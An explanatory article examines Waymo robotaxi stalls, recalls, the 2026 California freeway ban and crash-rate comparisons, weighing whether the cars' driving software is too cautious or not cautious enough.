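The most detailed figures come from a Fast Company investigation, which GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли* summarises in Ukrainian. Waymo's cars made nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or longer that day, and people had to move about 60 of them by hand. One robotaxi held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. Another delayed the fire crew heading to the burning substation by several minutes. At 5:46 p.m. the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine from reaching a different fire, according to San Francisco Chronicle reporting in Mass Transit's *CA* (2026). Waymo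 paused the service at 6 p.m.

If all 1,600 stops had happened at dark signals, the cars would have stopped about once for every four signals they crossed. The true ratio is probably lower, because some of the cars must have been stuck in the general traffic jam. Whether the checks were over-cautious depends on how the remote workers answered. If they almost always approved the car's plan, the checks delayed the cars a great deal and added very little safety. If they corrected one plan in fifty, the checks may well have prevented crashes.

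Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, wants the federal government to require operators to keep backup remote staff for emergencies. That would shorten the wait for remote help without changing how cautiously the cars drive. The wait would also be shorter if the cars sent fewer requests, but the software would then have to make more correct decisions without help.

### Stalls on other days, and longer trips

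Some stalls have happened in much more ordinary conditions. FOX 11's *Rogue Waymo causing traffic jams in Culver City* reports that in March 2026, residents of the city, near Los Angeles, filmed Waymo cars getting stuck over several days while turning right at the same junction. The repetition suggests that something about the junction caused the stalls, such as an error in the map or an object the cars kept misjudging. But nobody outside the company knows the cause, and an excessive weight in a cost function would look the same to onlookers.

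The evidence from 4 July 2026 is weaker. The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* describes cars stuck near San Francisco's Presidio, some of which ran out of power and needed a tow. Since they were in heavy traffic, it isn't clear that a less cautious planner would have freed them.

San Francisco's bus drivers have recorded more than 100 problem encounters with Waymo cars, and Cummings estimates that each such delay takes about 20 minutes to resolve, according to GSMinfo. These reports don't give a rate, and human drivers block buses too. Unsafe driving and blocking traffic can also occur together. In Austin, a Waymo car nearly hit a truck and then froze in the middle of the junction. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found both disrupted emergency responses and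 close calls with pedestrians and cyclists.

Caution has also lengthened passengers' journeys, though less because of the planner than because of where Waymo let it drive. Until November 2025 the cars kept mainly to city streets. Jacobs reports in *Waymo expands robotaxi service to freeways across San Francisco, LA, and Phoenix* that Waymo then began to use freeways in those cities when they were clearly faster. To illustrate with assumed speeds, a 20-kilometre trip takes about 13 minutes at a freeway average of 90 km/h and 34 minutes at a city average of 35 km/h. A fair comparison would time a robotaxi and a human driver on the same route at the same hour.

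### Five recalls in twelve months

Between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo issued at least five recalls because its cars had not been cautious enough. Such recalls are normally software updates, so the cars don't have to go back to a garage.

| Recall | Vehicles | Fault | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Moved off while a school bus was still signalling traffic to stop | Update finished on 17 November 2025 |
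| May 2026 | over 3,000 | Slowed but did not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads | Interim remedy |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Drove at speed into freeway construction zones | Update finished on 29 June 2026 |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes and kept driving | None by 30 November; freeway trips suspended |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Responded wrongly to people directing traffic by hand | Update finished on 6 November 2026 |

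The first of these began with software features meant to stop the cars from getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles, which Waymo describes in its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). In August 2025 Waymo released a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on while the red lights were still flashing or the stop arm was still out. No car hit anybody, but police issued 12 citations.

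Here a change in prediction led to a fault in how the software ranked its goals. The features had existed before without causing this behaviour. The fix was to stop the software from prioritising clearing the way over staying put. A hard constraint against moving would also have kept the car still, even when its forecast was wrong, but it could have left the car in the way when a bus or an ambulance really needed it to move.

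Waymo's cars continued to pass stopped school buses after the software update that was supposed to prevent it. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the fix had failed, because most of the known violations came after Waymo said it had deployed it, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The update may still have reduced the rate of violations, since the faulty software was in wide use for about two months, whereas the period since the update is about a year, and the fleet has grown. For example, if there were five violations a month before the update and one a month after it, the totals would be ten before and twelve after.

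### Closed freeway lanes

The June recall followed 13 entries into construction zones. Six happened in Phoenix in April 2026, when cars drove past ramp closure signs. The other seven happened in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, when cars drove between the cones marking a closed lane. One passenger that month told CBS News that his car sped up even though he could see construction signs and police in the distance (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

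In its filing, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo gives two possible reasons: the software did not recognise the construction zone, or it wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards. The second reason suggests that a car can be too cautious about one hazard and not cautious enough about another. Waymo does not name the other hazards, but stopping abruptly in a fast lane is an obvious candidate. A car that is very cautious about stopping there could seem reckless to construction workers.

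The update was meant to improve recognition of these zones, prioritise them over other hazards and make the car slow down when it might be in one. Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June. Eight more closed-lane incidents occurred between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) acted on two of the November events. On 5 November, three cars entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. On 6 November, a car on Interstate 280 tried to pass police who were running a traffic break. In a traffic break, Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, police weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on so that nobody overtakes and the road ahead clears. The Waymo car went onto the shoulder to get by, and an officer swerved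 in front of it to slow it down.

On 11 November, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The same day, Waymo suspended freeway rides in all its other markets (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). It could still test on California's freeways with trained staff at the wheel. To have the ban lifted, Waymo must show the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. At the end of November, the ban was still in force and Waymo had no final remedy.

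The ban makes many trips slower, and Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* says it could also change their routes and cost. Waymo stresses that the closed-lane incidents caused no injuries or collisions. But eleven harmless entries into closed lanes are very little evidence of safety. Even if one entry in five led to a collision, there would be about a 9% chance of seeing none in eleven. Road workers also cannot consent to that risk. The previous fix had lasted about three months, so it's hard to call the ban over-cautious.

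### Floods and hand signals

Flooding has caused trouble both when robotaxis kept driving and when they stopped. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed in May, concerns cars that detected a lane they might not be able to get through and slowed down without stopping. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that during a storm on 18 November, several cars got stuck on flooded streets and held up traffic until Waymo paused the service. A traffic jam alone doesn't show whether the cars stopped sensibly for deep water or needlessly for a puddle.

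The recall over hand signals followed a collision. A Waymo car obeyed an officer directing traffic, then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. A person would normally remember the last instruction and wait. But a car that always waited while the officer was out of sight could be stranded after the officer left, so the software has to estimate how long an instruction lasts.

### Which part of the software was responsible?

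Public evidence does not show which part of Waymo's system caused any of these events. Waymo is most specific in the school-bus filing, where it blames a change in prediction together with a wrong priority, but it doesn't say whether that priority was hand-written or learned. The construction-zone filing doesn't specify whether recognition or priorities were at fault, and there is no public explanation for the Culver City stalls.

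Waymo's researchers have published planners that learn by imitation and reinforcement learning, including ChauffeurNet, but those papers don't establish what runs in the taxis. We therefore can't treat a recall as evidence against learned objectives or a stall as evidence against hand-written ones.

Waymo may also have made its cars bolder on purpose. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* cites an earlier report that the company had made its driving software more aggressive so that the cars would drive confidently, and adds that this may have led to rasher behaviour. The recall filings give other reasons, and this secondhand account can't establish whether the change contributed to the recalls, because it includes no date for the change and no measurements from before and after it. The change could also have made the cars better at merging without affecting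 how they behaved around school buses.

### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Waymo claims that its cars, over the miles they have driven without a person at the wheel, have had 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes causing any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Potter (2026) reports these company figures in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

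How much the percentages mean depends on the human crash rate used for comparison. Human drivers crash once every 800,000 kilometres by one count given earlier and once every 24,800 by the other. A robotaxi fleet with one crash every 100,000 kilometres would have eight times the human crash rate by the first count and about a quarter of it by the second. A fair baseline has to cover the same streets and the same kinds of crash, which is difficult for minor crashes that go unreported.

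Serious crashes are easier to count consistently, but they are rare. Suppose the human rate implied 40 serious crashes over a fleet's mileage and the fleet had two. That is a 95% reduction, but with only two crashes, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 82% to 99%. Even at the low end, the fleet would be clearly safer than the baseline. Nobody can calculate the interval for Waymo's claim without the mileage and the number of crashes behind it.

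A low average crash rate can also hide conditions in which a fleet is dangerous. If a fleet were 95% safer than human drivers on 99.9% of its miles but ten times as dangerous on the other 0.1%, in construction zones, it would still be 94% safer overall, assuming human risk was the same everywhere. Waymo's claim and the DMV's ban are therefore compatible. Crash rates also exclude the ambulance's 40-minute wait, because it didn't involve a collision.

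Raw crash counts are even less informative, because they can't show on their own whether Waymo or a competitor such as Amazon's Zoox is safer. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that autonomous vehicles in California had 572 crashes in 2026 up to 19 November, 536 of them involving Waymo. If Waymo drove 99% of all the autonomous miles in the state, its crash rate per mile would be about 15% of the other operators' combined rate. If it drove 80% of them, its rate would be nearly four times theirs.

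The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company put more of them on the road. However, the newspaper's analysis of federal data found that Waymo's crashes per million miles were falling. The lower rate could reflect better software or a move to easier streets, since the company was expanding into new cities.

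### Does cautious braking get a car hit from behind?

Needless braking can move the danger to the car behind. Take a robotaxi travelling at 50 km/h that brakes at 8 m/s² for a false alarm. A driver behind who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs a gap of

13.9 × 1.5 + (13.9²/2) × (1/6 − 1/8) ≈ 25 metres

to avoid hitting it. That is the distance Intel gives as customary for German drivers at this speed, so there is nothing left over for anyone who reacts a little late. If the robotaxi brakes at 3 m/s² instead, a gap of about 7 metres is enough. The same false alarm is therefore much less dangerous if the car slows down gently at first and brakes harder only once it is sure.

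Neither Waymo's percentages nor the California totals show how often this happens. The totals count a crash the same way whether the robotaxi hit somebody or was stationary when somebody hit it. The usual rules about blame also hide the problem, because the car behind would be at fault under both RSS and nuPlan. A planner could therefore brake needlessly all the time and still have no at-fault collisions under either.

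Researchers would need to count how many times per million miles other vehicles hit robotaxis from behind, then compare that with the rate for human-driven cars on the same streets. They would also need to separate crashes in which the robotaxi had just braked unnecessarily from those in which it was waiting at a red light. A high rate in the first group would mean that some of the robotaxis' caution was causing crashes.
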